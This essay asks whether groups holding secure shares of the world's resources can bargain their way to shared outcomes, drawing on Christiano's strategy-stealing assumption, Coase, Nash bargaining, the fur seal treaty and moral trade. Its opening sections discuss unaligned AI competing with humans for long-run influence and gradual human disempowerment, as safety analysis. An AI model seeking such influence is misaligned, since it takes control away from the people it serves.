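# Can groups with secure shares of resources bargain their way to shared outcomes?

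## Why is a secure share of resources not enough to decide a shared outcome?

Much research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) aims at *intent alignment*, which means that an AI system tries to do what the person or group it serves wants. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave this definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) and again in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He compares the system to a hard-working human assistant. The assistant may buy apples when the employer prefers oranges and still count as aligned, because the definition covers motives, not knowledge or ability.

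An intent-aligned system serves a particular person or group. If every government, company and household had a capable one, these systems would pursue different goals wherever their owners did. The definition of intent alignment doesn't specify what happens when two owners want incompatible things, or how they could get something that neither can achieve alone.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues build a larger worry on this gap. They argue that governments, economies and other large social systems serve people tolerably well today partly because these systems depend on human work and participation. As AI takes over the work, that dependence weakens, and people may lose influence step by step without any machine seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent, and they class it as an existential catastrophe. In their view, giving everyone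 a faithful AI representative would not necessarily prevent it. Countries with excellent AI diplomats might still fail to stop an arms race. Much depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder when all the parties become more capable together, which nobody knows yet.

### Keeping a share

A more hopeful possibility is that groups that want different things can each hold on to what they have. Christiano named this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans can match, ending up with about as much influence. If the assumption holds, and unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources while humans control 99%, humans can expect to end up with about 99% of the influence. If the AI finds a brilliant way to invest or to settle other star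 systems, people with capable AI of their own can do the same. "Stealing" here means copying, and the term comes from game theory. In certain symmetric games, the first player could copy any winning strategy the second player had, which proves that the second player has none.

In this picture, the humans keep *flexible influence*, meaning influence whose holder can decide later what to use it for. Money and computing power are flexible in this sense, but a monument is not. Flexibility matters because contestants can compete for influence in the same way whatever they plan to do with it. In the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates this with a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The two behave identically while they gather resources and differ only at the end, when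 one makes happy lives and the other makes paperclips.

Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* provides the mathematics behind the assumption. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a prize, and the shares add up to one. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions just swaps their shares, so no player has a built-in advantage. Taylor proved that in a symmetric unit-sum game, if a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k greater than one, and knows how the other players choose their actions, then it can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation.

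The case of 99% against 1%, where k is 100, illustrates the proof. The majority divides itself into 99 blocks, each as large as the rival coalition, and each block chooses its actions by the rival's method, independently of the other blocks. There are now 100 groups of the same size playing in the same way. By symmetry, each expects the same amount, so the rival expects a hundredth of the prize and the majority expects the rest.

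This guarantees a coalition with 60% of the players a share of only one half, because the largest k that fits is 2. A reader replying to Taylor pointed out that the bound cannot be improved, since in some games a coalition of nearly two-thirds can get no more than half. Minorities have no guarantee. In a game Taylor constructed, each player picks a number and those who match the majority's pick divide the prize, so a coalition with more than half the players can agree on a random number among themselves and take almost everything. Copying a rival is also harder in practice than in the theorem. What gains resources in one place may gain nothing in another, so a group has to imitate how its rival plans for its circumstances, and Taylor thought it far from obvious how to do that.

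Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, including that humans need to stay alive while they compete. In the discussion below the post, he described it as something to assume for the sake of argument. For the same purpose, we can assume even more than he asked, that every group, including the small ones, permanently keeps its share of the world's resources.

### Steering what happens to everyone

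A group could capture influence and still not get an acceptable outcome. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, noticed that people used the phrase "strategy-stealing assumption" both for the narrow claim about capturing influence and for the stronger claim that capturing it would lead to an acceptable outcome.

In Taylor's proof, the 99 blocks never have to talk to one another. Each copies the rival and collects its hundredth of the prize, and the majority's total is the sum of these shares. This works because the only thing at stake is how to divide a fixed prize, so each block can protect its own share. A *collective outcome*, such as a worldwide ban on some weapon, holds for everyone at once, and no group can bring it about with its own share alone. All 99 blocks could therefore have secure shares and still fail to produce a ban.

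The fixed prize is an idealisation, and an example without it shows how large the gap can be. Suppose two groups each own half of one galaxy and race to settle a second. Each can burn part of its holding to move faster, and they receive shares of the second galaxy in proportion to what they burn. If each does the best it can given what the other does, both burn a quarter of a galaxy. Each is left with a quarter of the first galaxy and half of the second, or 0.75 galaxies in all. Had they agreed to burn nothing and split the second galaxy evenly, each would have had 1. Each still owns half of what remains, but has a quarter less than it would have had under the agreement.

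Carlsmith classes such races as negative-sum dynamics, in which competition leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative, and distinguishes them from true failures of strategy-stealing. His example of a true failure is a "locust-like" rival that values burning through resources for its own sake and so can't be persuaded to slow down. He regards ordinary races as the easier problem, at least in principle, because all the parties would welcome a way out. They need to coordinate through what he calls "suitably credible and stable commitments".

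A second example, which doesn't involve a race, comes from *Moral public goods are a big deal*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies how the arrival of advanced AI could go well. A million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else cares about, or with something that all million people value, such as flourishing civilisations. Each owner values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of civilisations, so an owner who switches to civilisations alone gives up nearly everything they care about. If everyone switches, each owner sees a million galaxies used for something worth a thousandth as much to them, for a total of a thousand times what they had before. Without an agreement, everyone sensibly sticks to simulations, and they all miss an outcome they would have preferred, even though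 each has complete control of a galaxy.

The example assumes that people value each extra galaxy as much as the last, and Forethought notes that the result fails for some other kinds of preference. The size of the gain hardly matters here. It is enough that owners with secure shares can miss out on a gain because none of them can achieve it alone.

### Ash, Birch and the Moon

Suppose two groups, Ash and Birch, control 60% and 40% of the world's resources, respectively. Both can reach the Moon, which nobody owns. Ash would like the near side, the side visible from Earth, to stay unmined, and values that at 30 units. Birch plans to mine there and would lose 20 units by giving that up. A unit can be any fixed amount of money or computing power that is worth the same to both groups.

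Ash's share lets it keep its own machines off the near side of the Moon, but gives it no control over Birch's. A bigger share would not help, because even if Ash had 99% of the world's resources, Birch could still send excavators there as long as the remaining 1% covered the cost of the trip. Ash might destroy the excavators, but then Birch's share would not be secure. Ash might also buy every available rocket, but that already involves making deals with the people who sell them.

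Birch can mine the Moon without asking anyone, but Ash can have an unmined Moon only if Birch agrees. So Birch, the smaller group, decides what the near side looks like for everybody. Ash needs everyone who is able to mine the Moon to refrain, so any one of them can prevent that outcome, regardless of strength.

Ash can, however, offer Birch a *side payment*, something of value given to win another party's consent. What each party gets if they make no deal is the *disagreement point* (also called the threat point or fallback position). Here, that means Birch mines and Ash puts up with it, which both can count as zero. If Ash pays p units under a deal, Ash gains 30 − p and Birch gains p − 20, so both gain whenever p is between 20 and 30. At 25 units, each gains 5. At 29, Birch gains 9 and Ash gains 1, but Ash should still accept if the alternative is nothing.

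Any such deal is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off by their own standards. The two gains always add up to 10, the difference between what the unmined Moon is worth to Ash and what Birch loses if it stays unmined. This total is the *surplus*, the value the deal creates beyond what the parties would have without it. The payment determines how they split it. Theorists have proposed rules for choosing a point in the range, the best known being the Nash bargaining solution, but Ash and Birch could in principle settle anywhere within it.

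If Ash valued the unmined Moon at only 15 units, it would not pay the 20 that Birch needs, and the Moon would be mined. No payment could leave both groups better off, so bargaining has not failed by the standard of mutual benefit, though Ash may disagree. Bargaining gives a group the collective outcomes for which it is willing and able to compensate those who lose by them, so a group that cares a great deal but owns little may be unable to afford most of the outcomes it wants.

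### The bargaining reply

The *bargaining reply* is the claim that groups with secure shares can obtain collective outcomes by making deals with one another. It generalises from the case in which the deal works. If it is right, keeping a share gives a group much more influence over the world than it seemed to. Flexible influence would include the ability to trade resources for other people's restraint, so a group that kept its share would also have a proportionate, or nearly proportionate, say in common affairs.

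Christiano leaned this way. He expected groups with diverse aims to eventually reach efficient outcomes, which no further deal could improve for everyone, though he allowed that bargaining might fail along the way. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* presents a more recent version of this view. It considers how humanity might reach a future close to the best one available. One route is for most people to converge on the right moral view and act on it, but Forethought puts more hope in partial convergence, with trade or compromise making up the difference. Capable AI might help by making deals easier to negotiate and promises easier to believe.

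How much weight the reply can bear depends on conditions that the Moon example quietly met. There are four.

- Everyone who can spoil the deal has to consent to it. Ash had one party to pay. If fifty groups could reach the Moon, Ash would need all fifty, and each would know that its signature was indispensable.
- The promises have to hold. Ash pays now, while Birch has to refrain from mining next year and every year after that, long after it has spent the money.
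- The fallback positions have to be tolerable. Birch's fallback was to go on with a mine it wanted anyway. A group that could threaten to wreck the Moon out of spite, or that could wait a century while its rival could not, would get better terms without owning anything more. Christiano listed "value-sensitive bargaining" among the ways in which strategy-stealing could fail for a related reason.
- The parties' values have to allow exchange. Birch had a price. Had its members believed that they had a sacred duty to mine the near side, or had Ash's members thought it shameful to pay for what Birch owed them in the first place, there would have been no range between 20 and 30 in which to meet.

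## How does bargaining turn separate shares into one shared outcome?

If the four conditions behind the Moon deal always hold, as we will assume for now, the bargaining reply is at its strongest and applies to any collective outcome and any number of groups. When an outcome is worth more to the groups that want it than the others would lose from it, the winners can compensate each loser in full and share the remainder among all the groups, so that every group comes out ahead. Scott Barrett makes the same point about treaties in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000), arguing that as long as cooperation produces a total gain, side payments allow states to find terms that leave every country better off than it would be without cooperation.

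Ronald Coase asked whether the outcome of bargaining depends on who starts out with the right to decide, and John Nash asked how the parties would divide the gain from an agreement.

### Coase's cattle

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Coase imagined a farmer and a cattle-raiser on neighbouring land with no fence between them. The cattle stray and ruin the farmer's crops. One steer destroys a ton a year, two destroy three tons and three destroy six. A ton sells for $1, so a third steer costs the farmer an extra $3.

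If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, the third steer adds $3 to the bill and is worth keeping only if it brings in more than that. If the law instead lets the cattle roam, the farmer would pay up to $3 for the herd to shrink from three to two, so a cattle-raiser who keeps the third steer turns down $3. Keeping the steer costs the cattle-raiser $3 either way, so the herd ends up the same size under either law.

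Coase thought it a mistake to ask only how to restrain the party that does the damage, because restraint harms that party too. Sometimes the cheapest remedy is for the victim to change plans. If a field earns the farmer $2 a year and the cattle do $3 of damage there, a cattle-raiser who is liable for the damage can pay the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the field unplanted, and both are better off.

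Coase also used a real case that an English court decided in 1879. A London confectioner had run noisy machinery for decades when a doctor built a consulting room against the kitchen wall and found that he couldn't hear patients' chests over the noise. The court ordered the confectioner to stop. But the confectioner could still have paid the doctor for permission to carry on, if the machines earned more than the noise cost the doctor. If the confectioner had won, the doctor could have paid him for quiet. If bargaining had cost nothing, the ruling would have settled only who had to pay whom, although the judges believed they were settling how people would use the land.

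This result is now known as the *Coase theorem*. If rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the right. The rights must be clear so that the parties know whose permission they need to buy.

The same is true of the Moon. So far, Birch has been free to mine, and Ash has had to pay to prevent it. If a treaty instead gave Ash a veto over mining on the near side, Birch would have to buy permission. But the mine is worth only 20 to Birch, and Ash would not accept less than 30, so the near side stays unmined in both cases. If Ash valued an unmined near side at only 15, Birch would mine in both cases, and under the veto would pay Ash between 15 and 20 for permission.

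The groups would care a great deal about which of them has the right to decide. If Birch is free to mine and Ash pays it 25 units not to, Birch ends up 5 units better off than with the mine. If Ash has a veto, Birch loses the mine's 20 units and receives nothing. At that price, the right to decide is worth 25 units to whichever group has it, and a group can have it without owning any more of the world's wealth. Being able to mine without asking gives Birch this right in effect, even though no court granted it.

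Coase's parties are businesses, which gain or lose only income, but what a group will pay for an unmined Moon also depends on how much it owns. A poorer Ash might be able to raise only 12 units to stop the mine, yet refuse to sell a veto for less than 30. The Moon then stays unmined if Ash starts with the veto and is mined if it doesn't. Both results are efficient, since no further deal would suit both groups, but the initial right decides between them even though bargaining is free. The more a collective outcome matters to a group relative to what it owns, the less the group can count on getting the same result with or without the initial right.

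Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic" and used it as a benchmark. In practice, people have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the others stick to it. If these steps cost more than the deal would gain, there is no deal, and the initial allocation of rights determines the outcome. For problems like factory smoke, which can affect a vast number of people, Coase thought government regulation might do better, although regulation also has costs and doing nothing is sometimes best. Seb Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could bring the world much closer to costless bargaining by finding counterparties, negotiating and checking compliance for their owners at very little cost.

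Groups can also avoid bargaining by enlarging one group's share until it contains the whole problem. Barrett gives the example of Iceland, which extended its claim over the surrounding fishing waters from 4 miles to 12 in 1958, to 50 in 1972 and to 200 in 1975. Once other countries accepted the claim, Iceland could keep foreign boats out and manage the fish itself. But this would not help a country on a shared inland sea where fish and pollution spread evenly, since sole control of one part of the water does little for the fish in it. It would help even less with a problem that needs a worldwide rule.

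### Nash's solution

Coase left the size of the payment to "the shrewdness of the farmer and the cattle-raiser as bargainers". Likewise, nothing so far in the Moon example favours one payment between 20 and 30 over another. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose one.

Nash described a negotiation by its *feasible set* and its *disagreement point*. The feasible set contains every agreement the parties could make, each plotted as a point on a graph that shows how much each party would value it. The parties can also agree to toss a weighted coin between two agreements, which makes the points on the line between them available too, so the set has no gaps or dents. The disagreement point is the value each party gets if they fail to agree, which Nash set at zero for both.

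The numbers measure how strongly a party prefers one thing to another, including how it feels about gambles. Their scale is arbitrary, like Celsius or Fahrenheit, so a 12 for one party and a 5 for the other does not mean the first is happier.

Nash then listed properties that a reasonable solution should have. Özgür Kıbrıs, in the survey *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (2008), sets them out as four axioms:

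- Efficiency: the parties never settle on a deal if another would be better for one of them and no worse for the other.
- Symmetry: if the situation looks the same from both sides, both parties gain the same amount.
- Scale invariance: measuring one party's preferences in different units makes no difference to the deal.
- Independence: if some options disappear but the deal the parties would have chosen is still available, they still choose it.

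Nash proved that only one rule, now called the *Nash bargaining solution*, satisfies all four. Under this rule, the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point, (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂), where u₁ and u₂ are what the two parties get from the deal and d₁ and d₂ are what they get without one.

On the Moon, where Ash pays p units, the product is (30 − p)(p − 20). A payment of 22 gives 8 × 2 = 16, a payment of 24 gives 6 × 4 = 24, and a payment of 29 gives 1 × 9 = 9. The product is largest at a payment of 25, which gives 5 × 5 = 25. Ash therefore pays 25 units, and the two sides split the surplus of 10 evenly.

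The axioms require the parties to choose the deal with the largest product of gains, and the proof is short. In any two-party negotiation, we can find this deal and, by scale invariance, change the units so that each party gains exactly 1 from it. Every available deal then lies on or below the line where the gains add up to 2. If a deal lay above the line, the parties could mix a small chance of it into the original deal and raise the product above 1, but 1 is already the largest product available.

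The real deals all fit inside a larger, imaginary set that is symmetrical and goes up to that line but not past it. In that larger set, by symmetry and efficiency, the parties would choose the deal where each gains 1. The real set also contains that deal, so by independence the parties choose it there too.

The Moon case doesn't require the whole proof, because the situation is symmetrical once Ash can compensate Birch in units that both value equally. Diffractor's post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* notes that in such cases every symmetrical rule makes the total as large as possible and splits the surplus in half.

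This calculation didn't use Ash's and Birch's shares of the world's resources, 60% and 40%. Resource shares affect the result only through how much the groups value the options and what they can fall back on. So Nash's solution doesn't guarantee a group a say in proportion to its share. Kıbrıs describes a weighted version, which drops the symmetry axiom and gives the parties unequal bargaining power. With weights of 60 and 40, Ash would pay 24 and gain 6, while Birch would gain 4. But the weights must be chosen beforehand, and the axioms give no reason to match them to the groups' resource shares.

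### Deals without money

The agreement in the Moon example depended on the payment. Suppose Ash owned nothing Birch wanted. The groups could then choose only a mine, no mine or a lottery between the two, and Birch would be worse off with anything except the mine. Birch would therefore refuse every offer, even though Ash would still gain 10 units more from an unmined Moon than Birch would lose.

Groups without a common currency may still be able to barter. In an example of Nash's, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. In the swap that maximizes the product of their gains, Bill trades everything but the box for everything but the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each on his own scale. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, but Bill gives it away because he has no better way to make the deal attractive to Jack. If the numbers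 are dollars and the two can use cash, Bill keeps the ball and pays Jack instead. The total gain rises from 17 to 18, and each gains 9. Barter can therefore produce a deal when one is possible, but it may waste some value and divide the gains quite differently than cash would.

Attitudes to risk also affect the terms. In Nash's solution, a party generally does better when the other side is more cautious about risk. Kıbrıs considers a country that wants to join the European Union (EU) and is negotiating over the tariff it may charge on EU goods in the meantime. The country wants a high tariff and the EU wants a low one. If neither side minds risk, Nash's solution sets the tariff halfway, at 50%. If the country is cautious in a way that Kıbrıs specifies, the tariff falls to about 33%. The country has the same fallback and the same options, but it would give up more to be sure of a deal.

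Not everyone accepts Nash's axioms. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky derived a different solution from four axioms that leave out independence, Nash's axiom about options that disappear. Suppose a law capped side payments at 25 units. Nash's solution would still be 25, since that payment would remain available. But the most Birch could gain would fall from 10 to 5, while Ash could still gain up to 10. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes gains proportional to these maximum gains, so Ash would have to gain twice as much as Birch, and the payment would drop to 23⅓.

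Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with *monotonicity*. If new options mean that one party could have more than before, whatever the other gains, that party should not end up with less. Nash's solution can violate this. Imagine a different negotiation, in which either group could gain 100 if the other gained nothing, or both could gain 75. Nash's solution is 75 each. Then someone thinks of a deal that would give Ash 100 and Birch 70. The product of their gains is larger, so Nash's solution moves there, and Birch loses 5 even though its options improved. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, both groups would rise to about 77.

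I don't expect real groups to be neutral about which rule to use. Each has a reason to favour the rule that gives it more, and the groups can end up bargaining over the rule as well.

### Finding a better deal and reaching it

The bargaining reply tends to confuse whether some deal would leave everyone better off with whether the parties will make it. Arithmetic can show whether such a deal exists, but whether the parties make it depends on what they do in the negotiation, which Nash's axioms don't explain. Efficiency is one of those axioms, so the theory assumes from the start that the parties take every available mutual gain.

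Nash defended the assumption by idealising the bargainers as highly rational and equally skilled, each knowing exactly what the other wants. Two such people would presumably agree. But suppose Ash insists it can't go above 21 and Birch insists it needs at least 29. Both are bluffing, and if neither can tell, the talks may collapse even though there is a surplus of 10 units to share. Kıbrıs points out that the axioms can also serve as advice to an arbitrator. In that role, they describe a fair deal without implying that anyone will reach it.

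Coase knew that people might manoeuvre when they bargain. For example, a cattle-raiser might enlarge the herd just to collect more money for shrinking it again. Coase regarded such moves as preliminaries that would not change the final result, but this is true only if the manoeuvring ends.

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash described a second way to arrive at a solution, by modeling the negotiation itself as a game in which each party chooses its moves. Such a model must specify what the parties can do and what happens if their demands clash, so it can at least represent a failure to agree.

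Barrett adds that a deal has to last. Barrett thinks countries can usually agree on how to divide the gains, with side payments if necessary, but that getting every country to join and then comply is harder, because no third party can enforce a treaty as a court enforces a contract. Krier mentions a related domestic problem, which the economist Daron Acemoglu calls the political Coase theorem: people with political power can't credibly promise not to exploit it later.

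### The fur seals of the North Pacific

Four governments once reached such a bargain over northern fur seals, which breed on a few islands in the North Pacific and spend much of their lives in the open sea. When the United States bought Alaska in 1867, it acquired the Pribilof Islands, where a large herd breeds, and could control the killing there. But ships began hunting the seals at sea in about 1868. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), many of the seals they took were females, often pregnant, and many others escaped wounded or sank before the hunters could collect their skins.

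The United States tried acting alone, declaring the eastern Bering Sea closed to sealers from every nation. NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* recounts that this led other nations to hunt in open water instead, and the herd shrank further. Owning the islands did not give the United States control over seals that had left them.

In 1897, the United States, Japan and Russia signed an agreement to protect the seals. According to a record of this *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*, it could take effect only if Britain joined, and Britain, which handled Canada's foreign relations, refused. The terms may have offered Britain too little. But the four governments found terms that suited them all in 1911. The Pribilof herd reached its low point, about 216,000 animals, in 1912.

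The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 banned hunting at sea in the North Pacific north of the thirtieth parallel, except by Indigenous people who hunted from canoes without firearms. Canada and Japan, whose ships did much of the hunting, gave up the most. In return, the United States and Russia each promised to give Canada 15% of the skins they took on their islands and Japan another 15%. Japan, which had a small herd on Robben Island, promised each of the other three countries 10% of the skins taken there.

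The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each when the treaty took effect, as an advance on future skins. The negotiators evidently worried that the United States might later stop the harvest and owe nothing, so the treaty entitled Canada and Japan to at least 1,000 skins each in any year with a commercial harvest, or $10,000 each in a year without one. The United States could suspend these payments if the herd fell below 100,000.

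The surplus came from replacing wasteful hunting at sea with hunting on land, where hunters could more easily spare the females and pick out young males. The same herd could then yield more skins, so the United States and Russia could give away 30% of their harvest and still gain. Because all four governments wanted much the same thing, the payment could be in sealskins.

Cheating was fairly easy to detect and unrewarding. Naval officers from any of the four countries could seize a ship caught hunting at sea, outside another member's territorial waters, and hand it to the ship's own government for trial. The members closed their ports to sealing ships and agreed to patrol the waters around the herds. They also banned imports of skins from these herds unless the country that owned the breeding ground had marked and certified them. The ban applied no matter who had caught the seals, so a fifth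 country that took up sealing would have had trouble selling its catch. Canada and Japan received most of their compensation year by year, which gave them a continuing reason to keep their ships at home.

The treaty stayed in force until 1941. NOAA Fisheries' *1961 Alaska Fur Seal Investigations* (1961) estimated that the Pribilof herd grew from about 200,000 to about 1.5 million over some forty years, and attributed the recovery to simple management on land that protected females and allowed only selected males to be killed. These measures would have achieved much less if ships had still been shooting females at sea. A new treaty followed in 1957 and lapsed in 1984. NOAA Fisheries' *Northern Fur Seals in Alaska* reports that by 1988 the herd had fallen to less than half its level in the late 1950s.

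The fur seal treaty had only four parties, which helped. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, by the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), argues that a small group can deter free riders, who benefit from a collective outcome without contributing to it, because each member knows that its defection could bring down the arrangement. If the seal treaty had collapsed, everyone could have gone back to hunting at sea, and all four countries would have lost. With many countries, one defection matters less, and the others have less reason to give up the agreement over it. FAO quotes Lynton Caldwell, a scholar of environmental policy, as saying that apart from the fur seal treaty, the international conservation agreements negotiated before 1970 may have made no significant difference to the world's fisheries and wildlife.

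## What can groups with different moral views gain by trading?

The four governments in the fur seal treaty all wanted sealskins, so they could compensate one another with them. Groups that disagree about right and wrong may have no such good that they all want. But the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Moral Trade* (2015), points out that their disagreement can make a deal possible, because each side can often help the other's cause while giving up little of its own. A *moral trade* is an exchange that each party believes, by its own moral view, makes the world better or better fulfils its duties.

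In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. She also cares somewhat about poverty and gives about $100 a year to relieve it. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to charities that help people in poor countries. He likes many vegetarian dishes but doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul is willing to give up meat because the deal sends several hundred dollars a year to the poor. Victoria wouldn't give that much for the sake of the poor alone, but she accepts because it roughly doubles what she achieves for animals.

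Ord defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". This excludes a swap in which one charity gives another a car in return for a website redesign. Both may think the swap makes the world better, but they trade because they need different things, and they could agree completely about morality. But the definition includes deals in which only one side has a moral motive, as when Victoria pays a stranger to give up meat.

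Moral trade can make the Moon deal possible when Ash has nothing else to offer, because Ash can offer to change its own conduct. Suppose Birch's members think it wrong to farm animals, while Ash's members farm them but don't care much either way. Birch would gain 25 units if Ash closed its farms, and Ash would lose 5. If Ash closes them in return for Birch leaving the near side unmined, Ash gains 30 and loses 5, while Birch gains 25 and loses 20, so both groups are better off.

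Governments already make deals that resemble this. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc cites the Amazon Fund, through which Norway and other rich countries pay Brazilian farmers to leave the rainforest standing. In an older kind of deal, the environmental group Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount in 1987, and Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon in return. More than 140 similar deals have followed.

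### Cancelling opposed efforts

People can trade even when they want opposite things. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity that is fighting a bill in Congress, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity that supports it. If the charities are equally effective, the two gifts cancel out. Both colleagues think well of Oxfam, so they agree to give it the $2,000 instead.

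The trade can work even if the planned gifts differ in size. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, each colleague could redirect $1,000, and he would still give $9,000 to gun control. It can also work if the colleagues disagree about how effective the campaigns are. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each would then see $1,000 to each side as a net gain of $500 for their own cause. The trade would instead send $2,000 to Oxfam, so each should accept it if a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as in their own campaign.

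Opposed causes in the United States take in hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars a year, so the potential savings are large. Before the 2012 presidential election, the tax law professor Eric Zolt set up a website, Repledge, to match donations to the Democrats with donations to the Republicans. The matched money would have gone to charities the donors chose, and the party that had raised more would have received only the surplus. Repledge never carried out a swap. Ord presumes that legal doubts stopped it, since the Federal Election Commission had split 3–3 on Zolt's request for advice. Pelc reports that the commission eventually approved the platform, but that Zolt lacked the roughly $2 million he estimated he needed to run it.

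Vote swapping got further, and it is more relevant to shared outcomes because everyone gets the same president. In 2000, websites paired supporters of Ralph Nader in closely fought states with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones, and each voted for the other's candidate. Gore gained a vote where it might decide the election, while Nader's national total, which had to reach 5% for him to get federal funding, stayed the same. A federal appeals court ruled in 2007 that the constitution protects such swaps if they are honest and no money changes hands.

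Both voters in such a pair preferred Gore to George W. Bush, so their deal stood to hurt Bush's supporters, who had no part in it. A moral trade is a Pareto improvement only for the people who make it. Ord accepts that trades can make the world worse in the view of outsiders, but thinks this is very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part. To take part, each group needs something to trade, and a group with few resources may have nothing to offer.

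### Trading when duties matter

Moral trade comes most naturally to consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Someone who wants less animal suffering has no reason to care whether the reduction comes from their own diet or from Paul's. Many people instead think of morality as duties and prohibitions that bind them personally. Ord argues that they can trade too, with some limits.

The clearest limit on trade between groups with different moral views is that they can't offer to do anything they believe is forbidden. A vegetarian who thinks it wrong to eat meat can't agree to eat it on Sundays, whatever she gets in return. She may also care much more about not eating meat herself than about whether her trading partner eats it, and so offer him less to stop. But if she thinks eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, she has at least some reason to want him to stop.

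A harder objection is that, on some views, an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the right reason, and Paul isn't giving up meat for the animals. Ord replies that Victoria's act of persuading him could still have moral worth. Societies also give people non-moral reasons to behave well, such as the threat of prison for murder, and few moral views object. Ord draws a further reason to trade, for those who care most about good character, from Aristotle's idea that people become just by doing just things. Paul may likewise grow more compassionate with practice.

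Some trades happen only because people have personal duties. Pelc describes two colleagues who swap shifts so that each can keep their own holy day. The Jewish colleague works at Christmas, and the Christian colleague works on the Jewish sabbath. This seems to be a moral trade by Ord's definition, which includes duties that differ only in whom they bind. Pelc classes it as ordinary trade because neither colleague wants to change what the other does. For Pelc, each party to a moral trade always wants to change what the other does, and would rather the other simply came to agree with them. Pelc therefore sees moral trade as a second-best solution, useful for as long as the disagreement lasts.

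People who believe in strict duties can also make better partners. Someone who believes that breaking a promise is wrong will keep a bargain even when nobody is watching. Under most forms of consequentialism, a person should break the bargain if that would do more good and carry no risk of a penalty or a damaged reputation.

### Two kinds of trust

In many moral trades, each side does its part out of the other's sight, over months or years. Victoria can't watch Paul eat, for example, whereas people buying fruit can usually see what they are getting. Ord calls confidence that the other side is doing what it promised *factual trust*. The parties can build this trust as businesses do, by inspecting each other's receipts and stopping if the other stops, or by each depositing money that they lose if they cheat. Contracts that AI systems enforce might eventually work better.

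*Counterfactual trust* is confidence that the other side wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. If Paul was about to become a vegetarian, Victoria gains nothing from a deal in which he agrees to become one. This question comes up constantly in moral trades but rarely in shops, where the greengrocer obviously wouldn't have given the vegetables away. Paul himself may not know what he would have done, and contract law can't help because no one can prove what would have happened without the deal. Long deals are harder still, since it is difficult to guess what someone would have been doing in ten years' time. Ord thinks counterfactual trust is easiest over a short period, such as a year, between friends or people known for their honesty.

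Someone might also start eating meat hoping that a vegetarian will pay them to stop, much as Coase's cattle-raiser might enlarge the herd. Ord answers that if offers in some area clearly did more harm than good, people would stop making them. That would limit the damage, but people would lose the honest trades too. The same problem arises in bargaining over the Moon. Birch could announce a mine it never meant to dig, and Ash would have to decide whether to pay without knowing Birch's real plans.

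### Do people want to trade?

Pelc tested whether Americans would accept the kind of deal that Rebecca and Christopher made. In the first of two surveys in 2024, Pelc asked 2,244 people to imagine having $100 for their side in either party politics or the dispute over abortion, and then meeting Taylor, who had $100 for the other side. A friend suggested that both give the money to a charity instead, such as a children's hospital or an animal shelter. For party politics, 86% accepted the deal, and for abortion 73% did.

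Pelc then tried to make the deal less attractive in a second survey of 2,139 Democrats and Republicans, run in the first four days of November 2024, just before the presidential election. The money would go to public parks, which Pelc expected people to feel less strongly about. Even so, 83% accepted, including 78% of strong partisans and 88% of moderates. The acceptance rate was almost the same whether the imagined partner was a moderate or a strongly committed opponent.

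Pelc expected people who reason about duties to be more reluctant than people who reason about consequences. The first survey weakly supported this, and the second found no relationship. Some participants in the first survey had read beforehand that members of Congress trade votes. Pelc thought this would make the deal seem normal, but it made people less willing. The effect was concentrated among those who leaned towards duties, who made up most of the sample.

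When asked for their main worry, more people chose distrust of Taylor than any other listed reason (305 of 1,122 for party politics and 256 of 1,122 for abortion). But for abortion, 329 people chose one of two objections of principle, either that the deal would betray their beliefs or that nobody should make deals over such beliefs. Some of the people with these objections might refuse whatever they were offered.

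Both surveys used imaginary money, so respondents lost nothing by accepting a deal and had no chance to cheat. Real donors are probably more like the strong partisans than the moderates. The results are good evidence that most Americans don't find such deals repugnant, but much weaker evidence that they would make and keep them.

People who are willing to trade still need something to offer each other. Pelc imagines a vegetarian and a campaigner for open-source software who are indifferent to each other's causes, so each can adopt the other's practice for a year with little moral sacrifice. Such pairs become rare when people's opinions on diet, software and everything else divide along the same political line. The two sides may then disagree about more and have fewer things that one wants and the other doesn't mind giving.

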